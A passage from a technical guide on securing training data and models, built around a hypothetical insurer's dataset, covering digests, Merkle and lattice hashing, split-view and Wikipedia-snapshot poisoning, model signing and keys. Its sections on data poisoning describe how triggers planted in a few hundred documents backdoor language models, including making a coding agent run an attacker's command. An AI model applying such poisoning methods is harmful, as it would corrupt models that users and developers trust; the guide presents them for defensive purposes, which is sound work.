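| File bytes | Confirming that a delivered or stored file is intact | Harmless reformatting changes the digest |
| Decoded content, such as an image's pixels | Finding the same content in different files | Different decoders may give slightly different content |
| Single records | Proving that a record belongs, or finding an altered one | One more digest to store for every record |
| Columns or cells of a table | Learning whether a change touched labels or something else | Far more digests to compute |
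| Tensors, the named arrays of weights in a model | Learning which part of a model changed | A change of precision alters nearly all of them |

File digests are a poor way to find duplicates. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited ten collections of images made from computer programs, most of them malicious. Researchers make these images by turning each program's bytes into pixels, then train a classifier on them to recognise families of malware.

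MalNet-Image is a collection of about 1.26 million images of Android apps. Its creators had discarded any app whose file digest they had already collected, and the audit confirmed that no file digest occurred twice. Yet 16.6 per cent of the images had at least one pixel-for-pixel copy. MalVis, a separate collection of 1.3 million images, also had no repeated file digests, but 15.6 per cent of its images had such a copy. Two apps can have different file digests but identical images if they contain the same code and differ only in their signing certificate and version number.

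Copied images made classifiers look more accurate than they were. In a smaller version of MalNet-Image, 14.9 per cent of the test images were identical to a training image. When Larson and Leach removed exact and near copies, one classifier's accuracy fell from 78.7 to 70.3 per cent. They also trained on sets of different sizes, with and without copies, and traced the drop to test images that had a copy in the training set. The effect varies between collections, and the same classifier lost less than one percentage point on one of the oldest. Exact digests cannot find near copies. Finding them requires perceptual hashes, which give similar images similar values.

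A content digest used to find duplicates should exclude the label. In one collection, 17,317 images of programs belonged to groups of identical images in which some were labelled malicious and others harmless. If the digest covered both image and label, these contradictory examples would have different digests, and the duplicate check would miss the conflict.

Digests of individual tensors are useful when a team fine-tunes only part of a model. Gan and Ghodsi suggest a separate digest for each layer, so that an auditor can confirm that the layers meant to stay frozen have not changed. For a model with 932 layers, the digests and accompanying data added only 0.11 per cent to its size.

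### Tying labels to records

A few altered labels can do serious damage without lowering a model's overall score. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a classifier to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. After Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, the model mistook an average of 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set for cars over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

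Overall accuracy is a poor alarm because errors on a rare class barely change it. If trucks make up 3 per cent of the test set, getting every truck wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The same would be true of any rare kind of claim at Larkfield.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the headline figure suggests. The 48 labels were 0.5 per cent of the dataset but about 26 per cent of the roughly 182 trucks used for training. Cars made up 84.4 per cent of the recordings, so a model that always predicted "car" would have scored almost as well as the real one. Dahme also reports a test with 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained.

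Dahme's defence is a Merkle tree with one leaf per recording. Each leaf covers the recording's identifier, its label, and the digests of the sound file and its features (the processed version of the sound that the model learns from). Before loading any data, the training program recomputes the root, compares it with a signed copy and stops if the two differ. Because each leaf ties a label to its recording, swapping the labels of a truck recording and a car recording changes the root, even though the number of recordings with each label stays the same.

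The program builds the tree only after generating the features, so it would not catch labels flipped earlier. Dahme gives no figures for the time or storage the tree requires.

*Poisoned Acoustics* concludes that cryptographic controls of this kind are the only reliable defence, but its own comparison of controls lists per-class accuracy as a way to detect flipped labels. After every training run, Larkfield should measure how many "investigate" claims its model gets right, even when all the digests match.

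### Finding the altered column, row or tensor

After a failed check, a team needs to know how much has changed. Two altered labels might call for a small retraining, while thousands would suggest a serious attack. Ali and Cassioli arrange the tree to match the file's structure so that it shows the extent of the change.

For a table, every cell has its own leaf, which includes the column name and row number. The value 42 in row 3 of the column "amount" goes into the hash as "col:amount:3:42". The cells of each column form a small tree, and a top-level tree joins the columns. Every row must have as many fields as the header, because the tree wouldn't cover an extra field and anyone could alter it unnoticed. For a model in the safetensors format, each leaf covers one tensor's name, number type, shape and contents, and the program sorts the leaves by name.

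Ali and Cassioli tested the design on small synthetic files, changing one cell or one byte of a tensor at a time. The program identified the changed cell or tensor in every trial. They acknowledge that any working implementation would do this, because each cell and tensor had its own leaf. An ordinary tree with one leaf per row could identify only the row.

The more detailed tree takes longer to build than the ordinary one. For tables of 50 rows, it took 4 times as long with 3 columns and 30 times as long with 30 columns. For models, it took 3 to 6 times as long. The build times were still short, at 995 milliseconds for a table of 800 rows and 10 columns. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of rows, a table of 1,000,000 rows and 10 columns would take about 21 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the ordinary tree.

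Inserting a row makes all the later rows appear to have changed, because each leaf contains a row number and those numbers increase by one. In a table of 20 rows, one insertion led the program to report between 12 and 16 altered rows, depending on the column. Larkfield could avoid this by using its permanent record identifiers instead of row numbers and sorting the leaves by identifier.

To find where a change occurred, the team needs the root and either the original tree or an authentic copy of the file from which to rebuild it. Ali and Cassioli point out that a plain signed list with one digest per column or tensor would locate a single change just as well, but they did not test one. All their files were under 2 megabytes. For a model with a few hundred tensors, the plain list is probably better because it is simpler. The tree is more useful when there are millions of items and someone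 needs short proofs about a few of them.

### Lattice hashing for data that changes often

A Merkle tree is awkward for records that change constantly. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) explains that fast updates are possible only if each machine keeps the whole tree in memory, and the tree grows with the dataset. Facebook needed to send frequent database updates to many machines, so it adopted a lattice hash called LtHash. The work needed to update an LtHash digest does not depend on the size of the dataset.

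LtHash turns each record into a list of 1,024 numbers between 0 and 65,535. The dataset's digest is the sum of these lists, position by position. Any total that reaches 65,536 wraps around to zero.

A small example uses three numbers per record, and each number wraps around to 0 at 100. Suppose claim 1 becomes (12, 80, 45) and claim 2 becomes (97, 33, 8). Their sum is (9, 13, 53). When someone corrects the label of claim 2, its list becomes (5, 61, 70). The program subtracts the old list from the sum and adds the new one to get (17, 41, 15). Adding claim 1 and the corrected claim 2 from scratch gives the same result.

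The full digest is 2,048 bytes long, and it needs this length to be secure. Combining ordinary 256-bit digests with XOR, which adds bits without carrying, would give a shorter digest but an insecure one. An attacker could prepare two versions of a few hundred records, then solve linear equations, much as with a CRC, to find a mixture of versions that matches the original digest. With LtHash, the attacker would need a mixture that makes all 1,024 sums match at once, and no known method finds one efficiently. According to comments in Meta's code, this version provides over 200 bits of security.

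Shorter versions are risky. Gan and Ghodsi use lattice hashing to check training data that arrives in random order, since a sum does not depend on order. However, their digest has only 32 numbers (64 bytes), and the Meta library on which they base their design requires at least 1,000. By a rough calculation, an attacker who could choose the contents of about 65,000 records could use a method David Wagner published in 2002 to match a 64-byte digest in around 2⁴⁶ steps, which is feasible on rented hardware.

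Repeated records are a problem whatever the digest's length. The documentation of *lthash-rs*, another implementation, warns that adding the same record 65,536 times returns every number in the sum to its starting value, so the digest is the same as if the record had never been added. Including a unique identifier in each record prevents this. If the order of the records matters, the program can include each record's position instead, as *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016) describes for lists.

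The program that maintains the sum must also subtract only records that are in the dataset. Meta's code does not check this, so a mistaken subtraction produces a digest that matches no real data. An occasional full recomputation would reveal the error.

Lattice hashing also lacks the short proofs that a Merkle tree provides. Developers of the Solana blockchain accepted that loss when they replaced a Merkle-based digest of all its accounts with a lattice hash. Prumo, Cesena and colleagues (2024) explain in *Homomorphic Hashing of Account State* that sorting the accounts and maintaining the tree would not scale to billions of accounts, and that the new digest cannot show whether a particular account is included. Larkfield's dataset has a million records and rarely changes, so a Merkle tree suits it better.

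### How long hashing takes

SHA-256 processes a file in order because the calculation for each 64-byte block depends on the result from the previous block. If one stream processes 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a 20-terabyte corpus takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes. With 32 streams at the same speed, it takes a little over 5 minutes.

Those figures assume a fast CPU and storage that can supply data as quickly as it is hashed, which is 64 gigabytes per second for 32 streams. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing an 8.6-gigabyte model on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest speed, a single stream would take almost 17 hours to hash the 20 terabytes. Hashing on graphics processors can be much faster.

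Running 32 streams also requires splitting the data into files or chunks and combining their digests with a manifest or a Merkle tree. The chunk size then becomes part of the canonical form, because changing it changes the root. BLAKE3 has a fixed internal chunk size and can use many processor cores on a single file. According to IETF's *The BLAKE3 Hashing Framework* (2024), BLAKE3 was about five times as fast as BLAKE2 in a single thread when it first appeared, and can be more than twenty times as fast on large inputs with several threads.

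Larkfield hardly needs the extra speed. At 2 kilobytes per record, its dataset is 2 gigabytes, and computing the file digests in one stream would take about a second at the assumed rate.

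## Checking data collected from the web

A digest helps only someone who has the data, but many public datasets are just lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION built for training image models, consists of about five billion image addresses, each with a caption. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and republishing them could raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user therefore downloads them from the original websites, often years after LAION made the list.

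Suppose Larkfield had sent its contractor a list of web addresses instead of the text of its 400,000 web records. A labeller opens a page about hail damage to a parked car and marks it "pay". Three months later, the training program fetches the page again. The site has changed hands, and the page now describes a staged collision. The model learns to pay such claims, although the labeller made no mistake and nobody changed Larkfield's files.

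### Split-view poisoning

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called split-view poisoning, in which the person who labels the data and the person who trains on it see different content at the same web address. An attacker can do this without breaking into a website. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new images from every address under it.

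The researchers looked up every domain in ten image datasets four times, once from each of two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed to find it. The final version of the study, which appeared in 2024, added three newer datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
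| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% |

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images, because collecting them had taken nearly a year. A curator should therefore compute each digest when first downloading the item, not when publishing the list.

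An attack on an old list matters only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, returning an error instead of an image. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the listed images on their domains and made few other requests. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Conceptual Captions 3M was downloaded at least 29 times a month.

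The researchers also simulated an attack locally. They picked 1,000 images from LAION-400M that had a word such as "apple" in the caption and were hosted on domains that were for sale, and replaced all of them with one unrelated picture. They trained a model on the altered dataset and checked whether it labelled that picture an apple. The attack worked for six of ten targets. A similar attack made the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

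For each target, the attacker needed to control only 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. However, all twenty attacks were carried out in the same training run, so the dataset contained about 20,000 replaced images, and a single run is not enough to measure how much the success rate would vary between runs.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had done this in practice. They looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the dataset's release. Among the domains with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M, one met both conditions, but its new owner was only serving adverts. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

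Deliberately poisoned data has since reached public web data by another route, through tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers build training sets. Of these, 14 came from Poison Fountain, which serves text and code with intentional errors. The other 550 came from tarpits, which serve endless generated pages to waste a crawler's time. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a published training dataset. The study does not show that any of this changed a model's behaviour.

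### What dataset publishers do now

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets, including Conceptual Captions 3M and four from LAION, began to offer a SHA-256 digest of each image. The researchers also added an option to check these digests to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, but users have to turn it on. The three datasets from 2023 that the researchers added to their study had no digests.

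Datasets are still commonly published as lists of links. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a revised LAION-5B, still a list, after removing 2,236 links to suspected child abuse images. According to Heise's *RE-LAION-5B*, LAION's datasets store a hash of each image file next to its address. LAION-DISCO-12M, announced in LAION's *News & releases*, is a collection of 12 million links to YouTube samples.

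Users should check what a published hash covers before relying on it. One edition of LAION-5B came with hashes of each image's address and caption text, so the hashes still match after someone replaces the image.

The NSA recommends that curators also periodically re-download their listed items and remove or flag any that have changed. This shortens the time an attack can last, but it does not protect anyone who downloads the dataset between checks.

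### What strict hash checks cost

With a strict check, the user discards every item whose digest differs from the published one. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the published digests are genuine and the curator saw clean data, but it also discards a lot of harmless data.

Carlini and colleagues had a copy of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018, and compared it with what the same addresses returned in 2023.

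| Result in 2023 | Images | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% |
| Online, but the digest differs | 1.8 million | 55% |
| Online, and the digest matches | 1.1 million | 33% |

A strict check would discard 62 per cent of the 2.9 million images still online. Websites routinely resize images, crop them or save them in a new format, and each of these alters the digest. The loss may also be uneven, since a website that re-encodes its whole collection would disappear from the dataset.

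Checking the mismatches by hand is impractical. An attacker who controlled 0.01 per cent of this dataset would control about 330 images. Even if all of them were among the 1.8 million mismatches, a reviewer would have to check roughly 5,500 images for each poisoned one. LAION made its digests optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

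A perceptual hash avoids most of this loss because it changes little when someone resizes or re-encodes the image. The user accepts any image whose hash is close enough to the published one. COYO-700M includes such hashes.

The same tolerance lets an attacker adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash is close to the original's. Perceptual hashes are good at catching accidental changes, such as a domain that now returns an advert for every address, but Carlini and colleagues conclude that they would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning.

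A user who cannot accept losing 1.8 million images could combine the two kinds of hash with a check on domain ownership. The user would keep every image whose SHA-256 digest matches and discard every image whose perceptual hash is far from the recorded one. The remaining images look like the originals but have different bytes, and the user would keep them only if the domain has the same owner as when the curator made the list. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only three of the domains with more than ten images had both changed files and a new purchase date, so the ownership rule would discard few images. It would not stop a website's existing owner, or an intruder on the site, from swapping the images.

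### Frontrunning a scheduled snapshot

Some datasets are copies of web content rather than lists of addresses. Wikipedia, for example, regularly publishes a snapshot of all its articles. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same files, so split-view poisoning does not work. However, an attacker can make a false edit just before the snapshot program copies the article. The edit stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it on Wikipedia minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

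When researchers studied the English Wikipedia in 2022, it started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, taking nearly a day. The researchers could usually use earlier snapshots to predict, to within about 30 minutes, when it would reach a given article. They also used 18 months of past edits, without making any of their own, to measure how quickly volunteers revert bad changes. About 32 per cent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

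An attacker's edit fails if it is made after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer reverts it first. The researchers calculated that a well-timed edit would avoid both problems in 6.5 per cent of articles.

That estimate is cautious in that the researchers assumed the worst timing for the attacker where the exact copying time was uncertain, and allowed only one attempt per article. But it also favours the attacker, because it assumes that Wikipedia would not block or slow down someone making an enormous number of edits, and it uses the timing that turned out best in hindsight. The figure is therefore better read as the chance that one timed edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could corrupt. Of the 35 editions in other languages that the researchers examined, 22 had a higher rate than the English one, and the highest was 25.3 per cent.

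Wikipedia could defend its snapshots by copying articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot tell when an edit has to be in place. If volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to revert a bad edit and the snapshot takes 24 hours to make, the chance that it captures the edit is about 2.5 ÷ 24, or 10 per cent. The fair comparison is with the 32 per cent of bad edits that last more than an hour, because the 6.5 per cent figure rests on harsher assumptions about timing.

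Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day before releasing it and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Volunteers revert about 50 per cent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the share of bad edits left in the snapshot would fall from about a half to a tenth. Neither method helps much with rarely read articles or with false claims that look plausible to an editor.

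Carlini and colleagues contacted Wikimedia researchers, who acknowledged the weakness. In May 2025, the NSA still described the snapshots as occurring at known times. Users can partly protect themselves by waiting for the next snapshot and removing any passage that editors have deleted in the meantime.

### Choosing a defence

Four defences avoid the losses of a strict hash check, and each suits a different kind of data.

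| Defence | When it is practical | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central copy: the curator distributes the data itself | The data is small enough to store, and the curator may legally share it | Someone has to pay for storage and handle legal claims |
| Pinned version: every training run uses one dated copy with a recorded digest | The team has its own copy and does not need recent data | Errors and withdrawn items stay in the copy |
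| Agreement across sites: the team accepts an item only if several websites have it | The content is widely repeated, such as well-known facts or popular images | Many sites may have copied one bad source |
| Delayed snapshot: the curator waits for corrections before publishing | Volunteers or staff review changes | Reviewers miss subtle edits |

Larkfield's best choice is to keep its own pinned copy. At 2 kilobytes each, its 400,000 web records need only 0.8 gigabytes. If the team stores the text when it first downloads each page, and uses that text for both labelling and training, later changes to the website won't affect the dataset. Larkfield still has to check that it may lawfully keep the text.

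A team should update its pinned copy when there is a good reason to delete something from it. The Decoder reports that people with older versions of LAION-5B can compare them with the revised list and remove the withdrawn items. The team should then record the result as a new version with a new digest.

For data crawled from the open web, where no trusted earlier version exists, the NSA recommends checking whether different sites agree. This would not suit Larkfield, because most accident descriptions appear on only one page. The NSA also advises organisations that lack the resources to examine web data properly not to use it for now.

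### Data that was bad from the start

A digest does not help if the attacker's page was already in place when the curator first downloaded it. The danger then depends on how much poisoned data the attacker has to plant.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published strong evidence that an attacker needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean a huge number of documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers also trained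 the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a string of random words. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

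The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the kind of training Larkfield does. The researchers taught an existing 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. This counts against an NSA suggestion, published a few months earlier, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison.

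However, the figure of 250 applies to a weak attack, since producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and does limited harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier studies found harder to plant. The researchers also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

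A 2026 follow-up suggests that teaching a model harmful behaviour takes far more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues planted documents that taught a coding agent to run an attacker's command. They gave the agent 32 tries at each test prompt and counted a success if any try produced the command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a model of 4 billion parameters produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts containing a rare trigger, compared with 20 per cent with 500,000. The rate reached about 93 per cent when the trigger was instead a company name that occurs naturally in file paths. Larger models were more vulnerable.

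An outsider also has to get the documents into the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated comments to estimate the chances for someone who posts on other people's websites. In a sample from Common Crawl, 3.4 per cent of pages had a comment section. Of the poisoned comments inserted there, 71.9 per cent survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the filters of a public training dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Automated posting could do this if the sites did not block it.

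Graf and colleagues found that the effect of such comments faded. Their poison, which favoured one company over a rival, raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for that company from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After clean training as an assistant, the model's preference was 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for an unpoisoned model. Larger models kept less of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that ordinary training examples correct a general preference but not a backdoor, because hardly any of them contain the backdoor's trigger.

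### Screening content before recording it

To catch data that was bad from the start, a team has to examine the content before computing the reference digests. Most existing filters are designed to remove spam, repetition and broken text, so a well-written false document passes them easily.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with output from Poison Fountain. Human reviewers found errors, such as reversed logic or misused functions, in 66.5 per cent of a sample of its code. Yet 93.6 per cent of its code passed the training-data filters for StarCoder2, a coding model, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code. A trivial change in punctuation raised the pass rate for tarpit text from 16.4 to 91.9 per cent.

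Language models were not reliable reviewers either. The researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human reviewers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that the rewriting removed crude poison, such as gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

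Filters built specifically to find poison do better. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that its filter for captioned images removed an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples in 19 test datasets, along with 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. Three other filters caught averages of 46.9, 36.5 and 7.4 per cent of the poisoned examples. The 5.4 per cent loss is much smaller than the 62 per cent that a strict hash check would discard from Conceptual Captions 3M.

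Even so, a text filter that missed only 1.6 per cent of poisoned documents would let 250 through if an attacker planted about 16,000. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that filters need to catch nearly everything. Their most effective documents were also hard to spot because they presented the harmful rule in ordinary prose, like technical documentation. Anthropic is more optimistic, calling poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the dataset, though this helps only if the defender does inspect it.

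Random reading is not enough for Larkfield. If 250 of its 400,000 web records were poisoned, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have slightly less than an even chance of seeing even one, and might not recognise it. The team should direct its effort at the places where outsiders can most easily add text:

- It can remove comment sections, or filter them separately from the main text, as Graf and colleagues suggest.
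- It can download each page twice, some weeks apart, and review the records whose text has changed.
- It can limit how many records come from any one website owner, so that an attacker needs many sites.
- It can search for unusual phrases that recur across unrelated pages, and read those records in full.

The last of these would find a fixed trigger phrase but not a false claim that is worded differently each time. After the review, the team should compute its digests from the stored copy that the reviewers read, because pages downloaded again could have changed since then.

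## Signing and verifying models and datasets

An intruder on the website that hosts Larkfield's language model could replace both the model and the digest shown next to the download link, just as someone with write access to Larkfield's cloud folder could replace both a file and its manifest entry.

The intruder cannot replace a digital signature in the same way, because the developer has no reason to keep the private key on the website. Larkfield still has to get the public key by a route the intruder does not control, but only once, because the same key verifies every later release. With digests alone, it would need such a route for every new file.

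Users can easily lose this advantage. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the model, its signature and the certificate containing the public key from NVIDIA's own catalogue service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three. A careful user would save the certificate from the first download, compare it with a copy from elsewhere, and use the saved copy from then on.

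### Signing a model step by step

A model is usually a folder of files containing the weights, settings, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces the model reads) and often a chat template (which arranges a conversation into the text the model receives). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that signing each file separately would let someone mix signed files from different versions. Each signature would be valid, but the combination might not work as the developer intended.

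The OpenSSF Model Signing format, or OMS, covers the whole folder with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released it in June 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. The publisher's signing program does the following:

1. It computes a digest of every file in the folder.
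2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It puts the manifest, the signature and the public key or certificates into one small signature file.

The publisher then ships the signature file alongside the model, whose own files stay exactly as they were. The user's program reverses the process:

1. It checks that the signer is the one the user expects.
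2. It checks the signature on the manifest.
3. It computes a new digest of each file on disk.
4. It compares these digests with the manifest, and rejects the model if any of them differ or a listed file is missing.

Red Hat demonstrates the check on one of IBM's Granite models. It signs the model's folder, then deletes one settings file, and verification fails even though the weights are intact.

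*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, suggests that model-sharing sites reject any file the manifest does not list. Larkfield should do the same, because a program added to the folder after signing could do harm without changing any signed file.

Some publishers sign only a model's weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds against these releases because it uses templates and wrapper code, which people often edit after signing. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open sites rarely do both.

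The same procedure works for datasets. Larkfield's contractor could sign the 1,000 labelled files as one bundle, which is small enough for the team to verify before training. Verification is harder when a training program shuffles together records from several suppliers, because a batch then matches no single signature. Gan and Ghodsi handle this by keeping a separate running total of digests for each supplier and checking each total against that supplier's signed value. However, the totals are complete only after the program has read all the data, by which time the model has trained on it.

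### Choosing and protecting keys

OMS does not require keys to come from a particular source. The main sources differ in how a user learns which key to trust and in what happens when something goes wrong.

| Method | Why the user trusts the key | If the key or login leaks | If the signer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | The signer handed over the public key in advance | Every user has to replace the public key | The same, if the signer could have kept a copy |
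| Company certificate | An authority the user trusts has certified whose key it is | The authority revokes the certificate, and users must check for revocations | The authority revokes the certificate |
| Sigstore | A short-lived certificate ties the key to a login | The thief can sign until the owner recovers the account | The company closes the account, and users stop accepting it for new releases |

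A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. Signers can certify their own keys, but a self-signed certificate is no more trustworthy than a key without a certificate, since anyone can make a self-signed certificate in any name.

Sigstore is a free public signing service that avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a newly created public key to that account and expires within minutes. The signing software signs the manifest, discards the private key and records the signature in a public log. The certificate will have expired by the time anyone verifies the model, so the verifier needs the log entry to show that the manifest was signed while the certificate was valid.

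To verify a model with the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user names both the expected account and the login provider. This is essential because anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore certificate. The public log shows who signs and when. A company that wants to keep this private can run its own Sigstore service.

A leaked key also casts doubt on older signatures. Suppose someone steals Larkfield's signing key in June, signs a harmful model and dates the signature to March. If the branch offices stop trusting the key, they must also reject the legitimate models it signed. They can keep accepting models signed before June if they have a dated record of signatures that the thief cannot alter.

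Most signature failures come from poor key management. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined signatures from 2023. On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, publishers had signed 97.1 per cent of files, but only 72.9 per cent of the signatures were valid. On PyPI, the main Python registry, 48.4 per cent were valid. Problems with public keys, such as expired or missing keys, caused over 99 per cent of the failures on both. The study somewhat overstates the failures, because it counted a key as expired even if it had been valid at the time of signing. Docker Hub, whose tool handles most of the signing automatically, had no failures, though the tool also prevents publishers from uploading bad signatures.

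Larkfield could use company certificates for its own models and keep the private key in a signing service that lets staff use the key but not copy it, so nobody can take it with them when they leave. For the contractor, a plain key pair is enough if someone at Larkfield confirms the public key by phone, using a number the team already had.

### Quantum-resistant signatures

The NSA advises organisations to use quantum-resistant signatures for the datasets on which they train and fine-tune models. The common signature schemes, RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a computer could work out a private key from the public key and sign anything in the victim's name. SHA-256 digests would remain safe, because quantum computers have no comparable shortcut against hash functions.

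The threat from quantum computers is less urgent for signatures than for encryption. An attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it years later, but a forged signature is useful only if someone still trusts the old key when the attacker makes it. The risk is greatest for records that must stay verifiable for many years. If a court in 2040 asks which model rejected a claim in 2026, an elliptic-curve signature may no longer be strong evidence that the record is genuine. Larkfield could avoid this by signing its old manifests again with a quantum-resistant scheme before computers that can forge the old signatures exist.

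NIST has standardised two suitable general-purpose schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 do not affect either, which is a further reason to switch. Their signatures are larger, at least about 2,400 bytes for ML-DSA and 7,900 for SLH-DSA, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve scheme, but the difference is negligible for a model of several gigabytes. During the changeover, a publisher can sign the same manifest with both an old and a new scheme, so that users whose software supports only one can still verify the model.

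### When to sign and when to verify

A signature protects a model only from signing until the last check. Suppose Larkfield's training run ends on Friday and the release staff sign the weights on Monday. Anyone who can write to the storage where the weights are kept could swap them over the weekend, and the staff would then sign the wrong model.

| Missing step | What could go unnoticed | Who could do it |
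|---|---|---|
| Signing when training ends | Someone swaps the weights before release | Employees with access to the training storage |
| Signing at publication | Someone releases a genuine model that nobody approved, such as an early test version | Anyone who can upload on the company's behalf |
| Verifying after download | The user receives an altered model | The hosting site, or an intruder there or on the connection |
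| Verifying just before loading | Someone alters the user's own copy | The user's employees, or an intruder on the user's machines |

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and adding another signature at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signatures alone would not expose a swap made earlier in the process.

Verifying a model's signature does not show that the model is current. Someone who controls a hosting site could offer an old release with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. Users therefore have to compare the version in the signed files with the version they meant to download.

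### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI divides signed claims about an artifact into three kinds. Each claim names the person or organisation making it, and the user decides whether to believe them.

| Kind of claim | Example from Larkfield | What the user still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | "The model we released has this digest" | That Larkfield released the right model |
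| Provenance | "We made this model by running this script on these 1,000 files" | That the run happened as described |
| Property | "This model sorted 94 per cent of our test claims correctly" | That the test was fair and the result honest |

An integrity claim is the easiest to check because the user can recompute the digest. A user can check a property claim by repeating the test, if Larkfield shares the test data. Provenance claims are harder to check. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), there is still no efficient cryptographic way to bind signed claims about training data to the models trained on it. The paper also notes that checking every contributor's signature can become a serious bottleneck, since some models have dozens of contributors.

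If a signed model turns out to be faulty, the signature is good evidence that the producer released it. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore goes too far when it also suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence.

### How many models and datasets are signed

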